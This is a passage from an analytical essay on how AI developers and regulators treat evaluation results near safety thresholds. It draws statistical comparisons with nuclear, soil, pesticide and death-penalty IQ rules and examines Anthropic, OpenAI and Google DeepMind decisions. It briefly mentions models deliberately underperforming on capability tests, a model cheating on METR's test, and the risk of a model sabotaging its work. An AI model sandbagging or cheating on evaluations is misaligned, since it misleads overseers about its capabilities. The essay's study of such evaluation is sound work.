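For AI models, a response between clearing and acting could be provisional safeguards while testing continues, such as access for vetted customers only or closer monitoring of use. The cost-based rule can show when this is worthwhile. Suppose again that a false alarm costs 1 and a false clearance costs 19. Provisional safeguards prevent 80 percent of the harm if the model is above the line, and waste 0.2 if it is below. The expected losses are:

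| Response | Expected loss | For 3 of 10 ($q = 0.113$) | Best when $q$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the model | $19q$ | 2.15 | below 1.3% |
| Provisional safeguards | $0.2(1-q) + 3.8q$ | 0.61 | 1.3% to 17% |
| Full safeguards | $1-q$ | 0.89 | above 17% |

The result whose interval straddles the threshold, for which the five rules gave opposite decisions, falls in the middle range. Provisional safeguards are better here than either clearing the model or treating it as fully dangerous. They also let the testers run the ten extra attempts without delaying the release or leaving the public exposed in the meantime.

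A graded rule can bring back the incentive to run weak tests. A developer whose model would need full safeguards might prefer to keep the result uncertain and apply only provisional ones. The rule can prevent this by setting an end date for the provisional period. If the uncertainty interval still includes the threshold on that date, the developer would have to apply the full safeguards until better evidence shows that the model doesn't need them.

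## How regulators outside AI treat results near a limit

Regulators of nuclear plants, contaminated land and food have compared uncertain estimates with fixed limits for decades, and American courts do the same with intelligence tests in death penalty cases. They all face estimates whose uncertainty intervals include the limit, but they give the benefit of the doubt to different parties.

### Nuclear plants: a mean estimate and a blurred line

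Operators of US nuclear plants need approval for many changes, such as testing some valves less often. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018) describes one way to show that a change adds little risk. The operator estimates how much the change would raise the core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage the reactor core.

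| Increase per million reactor-years | How the commission treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Considers it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 100 |
| Above 10 | Does not normally consider it |

A second set of guidelines, with values ten times lower, covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early.

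The operator gives each failure rate and human error probability a distribution, combines them by simulation, and compares the mean of the result with the guideline. Suppose the mean increase is 0.8 per million reactor-years, with a 90% range of 0.1 to 2.5. If the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the true increase has a 24% probability of being above 1. The estimate still falls in the lowest band because the initial comparison uses the mean, not an upper bound.

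The mean partly accounts for uncertainty. If the median in this example stayed at 0.5 but the range widened to 0.05 to 5, the mean would rise to 1.3 and the request would move into the middle band. The guide also warns operators to allow for errors that several parts share. If two valves have the same uncertain failure probability, with a mean of 1 in 1,000 and a 95th percentile ten times the median, the mean probability that both fail is about 7 in a million. Drawing a separate value for each valve would give only 1 in a million.

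Even when the mean is below the guideline, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects more detailed analysis and conducts a more intensive review as the result gets closer to a boundary. The operator must look for reasonable alternative assumptions that would make the result less acceptable, then either test their effect or explain why they don't apply to the plant. If a more pessimistic assumption about the plant's staff raised the mean from 0.8 to 1.4, the operator might have to show that the plant's total is below 100. It could also propose compensating measures or closer monitoring. NUREG-1855, the NRC's companion guidance on uncertainty, includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action among the ways to deal with risks that the analysis leaves out. An NRC training course on that guidance tells decision-makers to check whether uncertainties may put the result over the guidelines,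 and whether they can find and fix the main cause.

The guide calls the lines between the bands "intentionally blurry", so that the commission keeps its discretion. An operator with an estimate above a line can argue that its assumptions were too pessimistic. The operator must justify its methods and data, so doubt mostly counts against it, but a range that crosses a line doesn't automatically defeat the request. The commission can allow this flexibility because the guidelines already contain a margin. The commission says it chose a more restrictive policy than the law's basic standard of protection required, because of uncertainties and because safety problems continue to emerge.

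### Contaminated land: the gray region

Before investigators collect any soil, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asks them to decide how much error they can tolerate. In the EPA's data quality objectives process, they first choose a baseline condition as the null hypothesis, which should be the condition that would be more harmful to reject by mistake. At a site that may endanger health, the baseline is usually that the contaminant's average concentration exceeds the limit, so the soil counts as contaminated until the samples show otherwise.

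The investigators then mark out a gray region, a range of true values next to the limit where they accept a high risk of error because a mistake would matter little and avoiding it would cost too much. If the baseline is contamination, the gray region lies just below the limit, and the errors it tolerates are unnecessary cleanups of acceptable soil. The usual formula for the number of samples is

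$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} + \frac{z_{1-\alpha}^2}{2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between samples and $\Delta$ is the width of the gray region. The error rate $\alpha$ is the chance of declaring the soil clean when its average is at the limit, and $\beta$ is the chance of failing to declare it clean at the lower edge of the gray region. Each $z$ is the matching point of the normal distribution.

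A hypothetical site has a limit of 100 mg/kg and a standard deviation of 40 mg/kg. With $\alpha$ at 5 percent and $\beta$ at 20 percent, the investigators need the following numbers of samples.

| Gray region (mg/kg) | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 60 to 100 | 8 |
| 80 to 100 | 27 |
| 90 to 100 | 101 |
| 95 to 100 | 398 |

Halving the gray region takes about four times as many samples. If the investigators choose a gray region of 80 to 100 and their 27 samples average 90, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 103, which is above the limit of 100, so the site stays classified as contaminated. A site with a true average of 90 has only about a 35% chance of passing, which the investigators accepted when they chose the gray region. If they had instead presumed the site clean, the same sample average of 90 would leave it classified as clean.

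Doubt therefore counts against the party that wants to avoid a cleanup, because leaving people on contaminated soil would be worse than cleaning up acceptable soil. That party can reduce the risk of an unnecessary cleanup by paying for more samples. The gray region makes this tradeoff between sampling cost and the risk of unnecessary cleanup explicit in advance.

### Pesticides in food: doubt that favors the seller

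European Union law sets a maximum residue level for each combination of pesticide and food. Under the European Commission's guidance for pesticide laboratories, authorities subtract the measurement uncertainty from the result before they declare a sample non-compliant:

$$x - U > \text{limit}.$$

Here $x$ is the measured residue, and $U$ is by default 50 percent of $x$. A laboratory may use this default only if it can show that its own uncertainty is no larger. Under the default, half of $x$ has to exceed the limit, so $x$ must be more than twice the limit.

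For a limit of 0.01 mg/kg, a result of 0.018 is compliant because subtracting 50 percent for uncertainty leaves 0.009. A result of 0.021 is non-compliant because the same subtraction leaves 0.0105. This guard band favors the seller, much as the allowance police make for radar error favors the driver. It is meant to give authorities at least 97.5 percent confidence that the residue exceeds the limit before they take action.

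Allowing for measurement uncertainty lets many real violations pass. If the standard uncertainty is 25 percent of the true value, food with one and a half times the permitted residue has about a 9 percent chance of producing a result above twice the limit. In the European Food Safety Authority's figures for 2022, 3.7 percent of samples had results above the limit, but only 2.2 percent were non-compliant after allowing for uncertainty.

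The way the EU sets its limits makes this leniency easier to defend. The limits are based on the residue left when farmers use a pesticide correctly, provided that amount is safe, so most are well below the level at which harm is expected. A sample slightly above the limit usually points to bad farming practice more than to danger. Where a residue also exceeds the acute reference dose, the amount a person can safely eat in a day, the guidance allows authorities to subtract a smaller uncertainty as a precaution, which gives the seller less benefit of the doubt.

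### Intelligence tests and the death penalty

In 2002, the US Supreme Court ruled in Atkins v. Virginia that executing people with intellectual disability is unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the ruling left the states to determine who qualifies. Florida required a prisoner to show an IQ score of 70 or below before he could present any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall had taken nine tests over 40 years. The sentencing court excluded his two scores below 70, which left scores from 71 to 80, so he could not present other evidence.

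In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down Florida's rule that a defendant with an IQ score above 70 could not present further evidence of intellectual disability. The Court found that the rule created "an unacceptable risk" of executing people with intellectual disability. Florida had treated the score as final when experts would consider other evidence, and had ignored the test's standard error. The Court described a score as a range, for example five points on either side, so Hall's 71 became 66 to 76. A defendant whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be allowed to present additional evidence, including of how well he copes with daily life.

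A score whose margin of error includes the cutoff therefore leads to a wider inquiry. The state can't use that uncertainty to stop the inquiry, but the defendant still has to prove his disability. The majority also recognized that even consistent scores are not conclusive, because the same flaw may affect every test.

*Hall* did not settle how to combine several scores. The question arose again in the case of Joseph Smith, an Alabama prisoner who scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The trial judge called it a close case, considered other evidence and found that Smith was intellectually disabled. In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal without deciding how courts should treat multiple scores, which left the ruling in Smith's favor in place. The court published no vote count, but The New Republic inferred a 5–4 split from the separate opinions.

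Justice Samuel Alito's dissent describes three acceptable methods, in a part that three other justices joined. Courts could calculate a composite score, take the median, or let an expert judge where the scores cluster. Smith's median is 74. A composite takes more work, and no expert in the case calculated one. It would be lower than the average of 74.6, because scoring that low on five tests is rarer than scoring that low on one. If each test has a standard error of 3 and scores on different tests have a correlation of 0.8 in the population, the composite is 72.3, with a 95% interval of 69.4 to 75.2. If the correlation is 0.9, the interval is 70.8 to 76.3.

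Alito objects that the lower courts accepted that Smith's IQ "could be" 70 or less, when Smith had to show that it was. He would let courts reject a claim on scores alone if the composite's interval lies entirely above 70. On these assumptions, the outcome depends on the correlation between the tests. But even with the lower correlation and a flat prior, the probability that Smith's true score is 70 or below is about 6 percent, so the scores alone wouldn't prove his claim.

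Justice Sonia Sotomayor replies that the judge weighed the scores together with expert testimony and evidence of Smith's abilities, as clinicians do. Alito thinks facts such as Smith's difficulty buying groceries can't show where in the range his IQ lies. Sotomayor's argument is stronger if the law treats IQ as one indicator of a disability, but Alito's is stronger if the law separately requires an IQ of 70 or below.

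Whether an interval reaches the cutoff can also depend on the confidence level. For Smith's most recent score of 74, the 90% interval was 71 to 78 and the 95% interval was 70 to 79, so only the wider one reaches the cutoff. Another expert gave a range of 69 to 75 for the score of 72. That range extends one standard error on each side, so it is closer to a 68% interval. Alito notes that Hall did not specify a confidence level.

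### Why the doubt falls on different parties

The table compares the features that could explain these differences.

| Case | Who bears the doubt | Who usually produces the data | Margin already in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Mostly the operator | The operator | Yes |
| Contaminated land | The party that wants to avoid a cleanup | Often that party | Often |
| Pesticides | The public | The authorities | Usually a large one |
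| IQ scores | Both sides, in different ways | Experts for both sides | No |

No single feature explains every row. Nuclear and pesticide limits both contain margins, yet uncertainty about a result counts against the operator in the nuclear case and against the public in the pesticide case. This is partly because a core melt does far more harm than slightly too much pesticide on a lettuce. It is also partly because a nuclear operator knows its plant best and can produce more analysis, while a grocer may learn of a residue only when an inspector takes a sample.

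In capital cases, a mistake is severe, irreversible and a violation of a person's rights, which would justify giving the defendant the full benefit of the doubt. The justices gave less than that, probably because the score is only one part of the definition and other evidence was easy to obtain.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

Control of the evidence is the consideration that applies most directly to AI. An AI developer has the model, the tools and usually the test results, so its position is much closer to a nuclear operator's than a grocer's. This supports making the developer show that a model is below the threshold, particularly when it can easily run more tests.

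Whether a developer can reverse a release depends on how it releases the model. It can withdraw access to a model that it runs on its own servers, though this doesn't undo harm that has already happened, but it can't recall published weights. A result whose uncertainty interval spans the threshold should therefore count more heavily against publishing weights than against a limited release that the developer can monitor and end.

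The argument from personal rights hardly applies to AI safeguards. Extra safeguards cost a company money and may deprive users of something useful, but they don't punish anyone. Requiring 97.5 percent confidence before acting makes more sense when an authority wants to penalize a seller than when a developer is deciding whether to add monitoring. The requirement would be more relevant if a regulator wanted to fine the developer over the same result.

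Developers should be most careful with the argument from built-in margins. The nuclear commission can compare a mean with its guideline because the guideline is stricter than basic protection requires. An AI threshold set at the point where a model becomes dangerous has no such margin, so comparing the best estimate with it would give up protection that the nuclear rule keeps. A developer that sets its threshold well below that point has a better case for using the mean. If it also adds a wide guard band, it might count the same uncertainty twice.

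The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's flexibility also depends on outside review. Regulatory Guide 1.174 does not extend that flexibility to changes that operators approve themselves. If the estimate for such a change exceeds the guideline, the operator may not treat the guideline as met, though it can send the case to the commission with more information. A developer that judges its own models is in the same position as that operator, so it can't excuse an estimate above its threshold by arguing that the threshold is approximate.

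### When the method is unsettled

All four practices rely on measurement methods that are more settled than those for AI. Nuclear analysts have an industry standard and what the commission calls consensus models, which have a published basis and are peer reviewed and widely adopted. The 50 percent allowance for pesticides reflects how much results differ between European laboratories. No comparable figure exists for AI evaluations. Several institutes could produce one by independently testing the same model with their own prompts and tools and publishing the spread of their results, though this figure would not reflect errors that all the institutes share.

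If the threshold is a success rate of 0.40, testing with a gray region of 0.30 to 0.40 takes about 150 attempts, at the same error rates as in the soil example. Narrowing the region to 0.35 to 0.40 takes about 600, which would cost around 50,000 dollars at AISI's price for a run of the 32-step attack. The extra attempts wouldn't correct for weak elicitation, so the gray region needn't be much narrower than the increase in success rate that better prompting might still produce.

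Nobody can calculate some contributions to a nuclear plant's risk, such as the influence of its organization. In its guide, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests widening the analysis, applying stricter guidelines or arguing that the missing part wouldn't change the decision. An operator can also design a proposed change so that the main uncertainties don't affect the decision. If an AI developer is mainly unsure what anonymous attackers could get from a model, it could similarly limit the release to vetted customers.

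The dispute over Smith's scores has a close parallel in AI capability testing. In a part of his dissent that only Justice Clarence Thomas joined, Alito argues that higher scores are more informative, because anxiety, poor sleep or deliberate failure can lower a score and little can raise it. Sotomayor cites experts who reject this as a general rule. For AI models, Alito's argument is reasonable where the main errors are weak prompting and deliberate underperformance, and it favors giving the most weight to the best result from a sound test. It fails if the model cheated or had seen the answers, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Anyone relying on a model's best score therefore has to check first how the model achieved it.

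## How AI developers treat results near their thresholds

AI developers write the thresholds for their own models, run most of the tests and decide whether the results cross a threshold. That decision can be uncertain because the tests are imprecise. It can also be unclear which results would meet a threshold, because developers usually describe thresholds in words. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all had to classify models under both kinds of uncertainty.

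### What the frameworks presume

In May 2025, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, put the burden of proof on the company. According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic had to apply a higher AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of deployment and security measures, if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. "Sufficiently far below" implies a guard band, but Anthropic did not specify how wide it should be.

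OpenAI treated GPT-5 similarly in 2025. Its "High" threshold in biology covers models that give novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met this description but treated it as High to be cautious. In cybersecurity, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "Critical" capability, the level above High, and in September it declared that the model had reached that level. A Critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

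Readers can't tell from "no definitive evidence" or "cannot rule out" how likely it is that a threshold has been crossed. If a developer wants 95 percent confidence before it declares a threshold crossed or rules out a crossing, both phrases fit any probability between 5 and 95 percent.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels so that it can examine a model more closely before the model reaches one. This gap is a safety buffer that has to cover more than a guard band does. Suppose a critical level corresponds to 60 percent success on a test. With 100 attempts, sampling error calls for a guard band of about 8 points. If better prompting could add 10 points, and further training before the next test could add another 5, the alert threshold should be at about 37 percent.

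A buffer helps only if the test measures what the threshold describes. Anterola and colleagues report that in November 2025 Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below the company's only critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That level requires "additional expected harm at severe scale", which no test of a model measures directly. The assessment therefore has to rely heavily on judgement about which test results would imply severe harm.

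### Claude Opus 4 and the novice trial

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, after tests gave mixed results. The markers in the table are the values Anthropic set for interpreting each test.

| Test of biological capability | Marker | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices planning to acquire a weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% |
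| Second long virology task | Same | 72% |
| Specialist knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A full success for at least one pathogen | None |

The first row comes from an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

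Both ratios are below 2.8, which is acceptable at face value, but Anthropic cleared only Sonnet 4. It said Opus 4's result was "sufficiently close" to the marker that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

Anthropic gave no interval for either ratio and didn't define the ± beside the averages. Fieller's method, which gives an interval for the ratio of two uncertain averages, can show how much that definition matters. The interval contains every ratio $r$ for which the assisted group's average does not differ significantly from $r$ times the control group's average.

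| If the ± means | 95% interval, Opus 4 | 95% interval, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation among nine participants | 1.8 to 3.9 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| A 95% interval for the average | 1.6 to 5.4 | 1.0 to 3.6 |
| One standard error of the average | Above 1.05, with no upper limit | Above 0.6, with no upper limit |

The last row has no upper limit because the control group's true average could then be close to zero, and dividing by a number near zero gives an enormous ratio.

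Opus 4's interval contains 2.8 under every reading, so Anthropic was right that the trial couldn't rule out the higher level. Sonnet 4's interval excludes 2.8 only under the first reading. That reading may well be correct, and Deloitte's specialists also found Sonnet 4 clearly less helpful than Opus 4. However, the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. Sonnet 4 also scored 55 and 64 percent on the two virology tasks, in the middle zone where Anthropic's rule is to do additional evaluation. Anthropic planned further analysis but didn't expect it to change the decision.

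The upper marker had a different problem. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* includes the objection that five times a control score of 25 percent is 125 percent, which nobody can reach. A reply there concedes that the measure is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic's alternative marker, a raw uplift of at least 0.8, would also have been unreachable if it meant the difference between the two scores, because the control group's average left room for only 75 points. The trial could therefore have left it unclear whether Opus 4 was above the threshold, but could hardly have shown that it was.

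Anthropic presented its decision to apply the safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution that its policy allowed, and said it might remove them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. But the policy required the safeguards once Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, so calling the decision voluntary makes the rule sound weaker than it was.

### Expert uplift against a marker of 2

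At the next level up, Anthropic asked whether a model could help specialists. People with PhD-level expertise wrote step-by-step protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders scored each protocol and counted its critical failures, out of a possible 18. Before the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered two signals of increasing capability: uplift above 2 times and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

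Anterola and colleagues object that the published uplift figures lack confidence intervals. They are right about the ratios in the text of Anthropic's system cards. The last column below shows how wide the intervals would be if each group's average had a standard error of 0.04. That figure is invented, but it is close to the standard error for a group of nine or ten participants with the same spread as in the novice trial.

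| Model | Average score | Critical failures | Uplift | Illustrative 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 9.57 | 1.32 | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 8.36 | 1.82 | 1.3 to 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 5.8 | 1.97 | 1.5 to 2.6 |

With these intervals, the ratios' apparent steady climb toward 2 could be due to chance. The rise from 1.82 to 1.97 would have a p-value of about 0.7, and even the rise from 1.32 to 1.97 would have one of about 0.06. The intervals for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 would both include the marker of 2. If participants' scores varied by 13 points, it would take roughly 2,000 people in each group to confirm that a measured ratio of 1.97 was below 2.

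Participants also had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, which raised the control group's score as well. Anthropic therefore compared each model with its own control group. This is sensible, but it makes the marker harder to reach in the longer trial. The implied control averages are 0.27 and 0.34, so doubling them requires a score of 0.55 in the Opus 4 trial and 0.68 in the Opus 4.5 trial.

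In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5's average as 0.61 instead of 0.668. If the control average stayed the same, that would mean an uplift of 1.80 times, slightly less than Opus 4's 1.82, so the last increase in the trend would disappear. Opus 4.6 averaged only 0.52, in a three-day trial. Critical failures fell from 9.57 to 5.8 over the first three models, then rose to 6.6. These trials support the claim that recent models help experts more than the internet alone does, but they don't show how fast that benefit is growing or whether it has doubled experts' scores.

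Anthropic also changed the marker for critical failures between these two cards, from fewer than 4.5 to fewer than 1.8, saying the lower number better represents the obstacles people meet when they turn a protocol into physical work. The change has a good rationale, since Anthropic had already noted that a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. It did not alter the results for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, because neither would have crossed the old marker. But Anthropic made the change when Opus 4.5 was about one failure away from the old marker, and a developer that can change a marker as its models approach it needs outside review of such changes.

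In another trial, Anthropic split twenty molecular biologists with PhDs into a group with access to a model and a group without it. The group with access scored about twice as high, though the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be both highly creative and likely to succeed. Anthropic also reported no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. This is weak reassurance, because a trial with ten people in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least 1.3 standard deviations.

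*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for such trials, recommending that they report confidence intervals and have at least 95 percent power to detect the smallest effect of concern, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. In the expert trial, suppose the developer wants a 95 percent chance of ruling out uplift of 2 times, scores vary by 13 points, and the control average is 0.34. The trial would need about 32 people per group if the true uplift were 1.5 times, and about 200 per group if it were 1.8 times. Recruiting 64 virology experts in total would be difficult, and recruiting 400 may be impossible, so some results near the marker will stay inconclusive.

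Anthropic's numbers can be criticized this way partly because the company published them. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. The others included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### From set markers to a "compelling argument"

Anthropic also set numerical markers for automated AI research. It usually compared scores directly with these markers, without allowing for sampling error. For one programming task, Anthropic would rule out a certain level of software skill if fewer than 20 percent of trials succeeded. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials, so Anthropic could not use the task to rule out that skill. Nine or fewer successes would have met the condition, but a model with a true success rate of exactly 20 percent would score that low 56 percent of the time. Ruling out a 20 percent rate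 with 95 percent confidence would require 4 or fewer successes.

Newer models soon exceeded these markers. Anthropic treated a score below 0.6 on a set of research tasks as ruling out the ability to replace one of its entry-level researchers, and a higher score as a reason for closer scrutiny. Opus 4 scored 0.355. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, so Anthropic considered other evidence, including a survey of 18 employees, none of whom believed that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic followed its rule, but a score 0.005 lower would have ruled out this ability, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

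By Opus 4.6, most of the automated tests no longer helped. Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone" where it was difficult to cleanly rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and unclear how far away the threshold was. Its decision relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, with no cutoff set in advance. When asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, 11 called it unlikely, 3 called it likely with better tools, and 2 thought it was already possible. Anthropic discounted the last five answers and gave a final count of zero. Five of 16 is 31 percent, with an exact 95% interval of 11 to 59 percent, so the strength of this evidence depends on why Anthropic discounted them. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but, as a precaution, published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as the policy required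 for models above the threshold.

Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports that quantify risk across its deployed models. According to Anterola and colleagues, the April version, 3.2, names two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but no longer specifies which test results would indicate that a model had crossed them. It instead calls for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm.

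The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. The higher one, CB-2, concerns help for more capable groups seeking weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19. In assessing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. It also wrote that, if CB-2 is read literally, "many models already" give the significant help it describes. Anthropic still placed Opus 4.7 below CB-2 because it thought the literal reading did not match the intended risk well. It expected to revise the wording.

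A larger trial couldn't settle this kind of doubt, because the threshold can be unclear even when the estimate is clear, and the developer decides what the threshold means after seeing the model. Anthropic may be right about the purpose of CB-2, but an outsider can't check its decision against the published wording, which implies the opposite decision.

In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It also found that the model was not close to substituting for its research staff and did not cross the threshold for dramatically accelerating AI progress. It rated the model's alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, as "very low". In September, Anthropic raised this rating to "low" for newer models, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

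### Whether precaution follows the safeguards

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that level. For Opus 4.6, the evidence at the next level, ASL-4, was also mixed, but Anthropic estimated that the model was below the threshold, based on expert testing and quantitative risk modeling. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's first model to pass the rule-out marker on all six of its short computational biology tasks, and it beat human experts on another biology test.

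A possible explanation is that only the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing them before any model required them. ASL-4 was less developed. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Its May 2025 policy did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for it in Opus 4. The system cards described the capability that would require ASL-4, so there was a criterion for ruling it out, but the public could not see which safeguards a doubtful result would have triggered.

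The evidence of danger was also weaker at the higher level. Experts using Opus 4.6 still made 6.6 critical failures on average, and over a dozen specialists found that the model rarely produced new biological insights. A developer that applied one standard consistently might have reached the same decisions. With so few cases, outsiders can't tell whether the decisions differed because of readiness or evidence.

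Preparing safeguards early is sensible because a developer can then treat a doubtful result as a crossing without delaying a release, so a false alarm does little harm. If the safeguards don't exist, the same decision could hold back a product for months, which gives the developer a strong reason to find the evidence reassuring. A rule that weighs the consequences of each error would count the losses from delay, but it would also count the greater harm that a higher threshold represents.

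The unevenness is clearer in cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Claude Mythos Preview's completion of the 32-step attack could not trigger any safeguard under it. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5, which had completed fewer runs, as High and introduced safeguards and a program for trusted users. Anthropic explained in the Opus 4.5 card that it made no commitment on cyber capabilities because it was too uncertain whether a single cyberattack could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. It still tested for these capabilities and applied safeguards. Anthropic left out the threshold because of uncertainty about the scale of harm, although uncertainty about a model's ability in biology led it to add protections.

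In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the outside commentator thezvi says Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3. But he thinks Anthropic's decision process is breaking down and was not on track to reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more fundamental criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviews five frameworks from March 2025 or earlier. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, but the views are the writers' own. Like Barnett and Thiergart, they regard a test result as only a lower bound on a model's capability, and they object that developers treat it as the actual capability. They illustrate this by adding words they consider missing from the developers' own sentences. For example,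 where Google DeepMind describes measures for models that pose severe risks, they insert "we assess to" before "pose".

They also object that none of the frameworks provides for estimating probabilities. They want developers to estimate the chance of overlooking a dangerous capability, the chance of failing to detect it in testing, and the risk that remains after safeguards. The second estimate would change how developers interpret a clean test result. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being above the threshold, and the tests miss one in five models that are above it but never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the model still has about a 2 percent chance of being above the threshold. If a developer cleared ten such models, the chance that at least one was above it would be about 20 percent.

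Collman and colleagues say that established risk management requires such a number even though developers could object that it would be a guess, and that NASA publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. They suspect that AI companies avoid giving a number because an honest total would look unacceptable. That motive is plausible, but their essay doesn't establish it, and their case for reporting the chance of a missed capability doesn't depend on it.

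The criticism is too broad in one respect, because Anthropic's system cards do allow for missed capabilities. For many automated tests, the company reports the highest score across several versions of a model, including versions without safety training. It also applied safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous. Since the review, it has promised to quantify risk in its Risk Reports. But readers still can't learn from any of this how often its tests would miss a dangerous model, so the central criticism still applies to the cards.

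*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the developer would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

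Stelling and colleagues found that a framework combining the best existing practice on each criterion would score 51 percent overall, but only 28 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes thresholds. A developer could improve its governance considerably by copying its competitors, but none offers a good model for deciding when a risk is too high. The study also found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Outsiders then can't predict what a company will do after a doubtful result, or show afterwards that it broke a commitment.

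Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement, that they looked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and that a company's practice may differ from what it writes down. These percentages therefore do not measure safety. One of the researchers was also an author of the earlier paper that their benchmark comes from. The low scores for risk tolerance are still easy to verify, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a measurable limit.

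### The case for overall judgement

Developers have good reasons not to base a decision on a single number. Anthropic notes that written plans are a much weaker test than real attempts, which also depend on hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It doesn't know how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift. In the Opus 4 tests, the model exceeded one marker for danger and fell far short of another, so someone had to weigh the two results. Tests also become less informative over time. Anthropic argues that its automated research tasks resemble parts of a junior researcher's day, whereas the threshold concerns the whole job, including long projects and work with colleagues.

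Thresholds fixed in advance can also be badly chosen. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets explicit criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. One criterion required at least 10 percent of ratings to be at expert level, and the actual shares ranged from 19 to 69 percent. Another required at least 70 percent of testing teams to have a qualifying conversation. All four kinds of weapon exceeded both criteria, so neither could separate the more worrying results from the rest. Two other criteria did, and only radiological weapons met both of those.

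These are arguments against automatic triggers, but they don't justify omitting an interval from an uplift ratio or waiting until after testing to decide how much a staff survey will count. A developer could keep its overall judgement and still record, before the tests, which results would change its mind and in which direction. Afterwards it could publish its probability that the model is above the threshold. Readers could then see whether "cannot rule out" meant 6 percent or 60 percent, and whether the company applied safeguards at the same probability in biology as in cybersecurity.

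## How AI laws and codes treat estimates near a line

Lawmakers have preferred numerical thresholds, usually an amount of training compute, while developers mostly describe theirs in words. Developers have to estimate their compute, often before training begins, so it can be unclear whether a model crosses even an exact threshold.

### The EU's compute line

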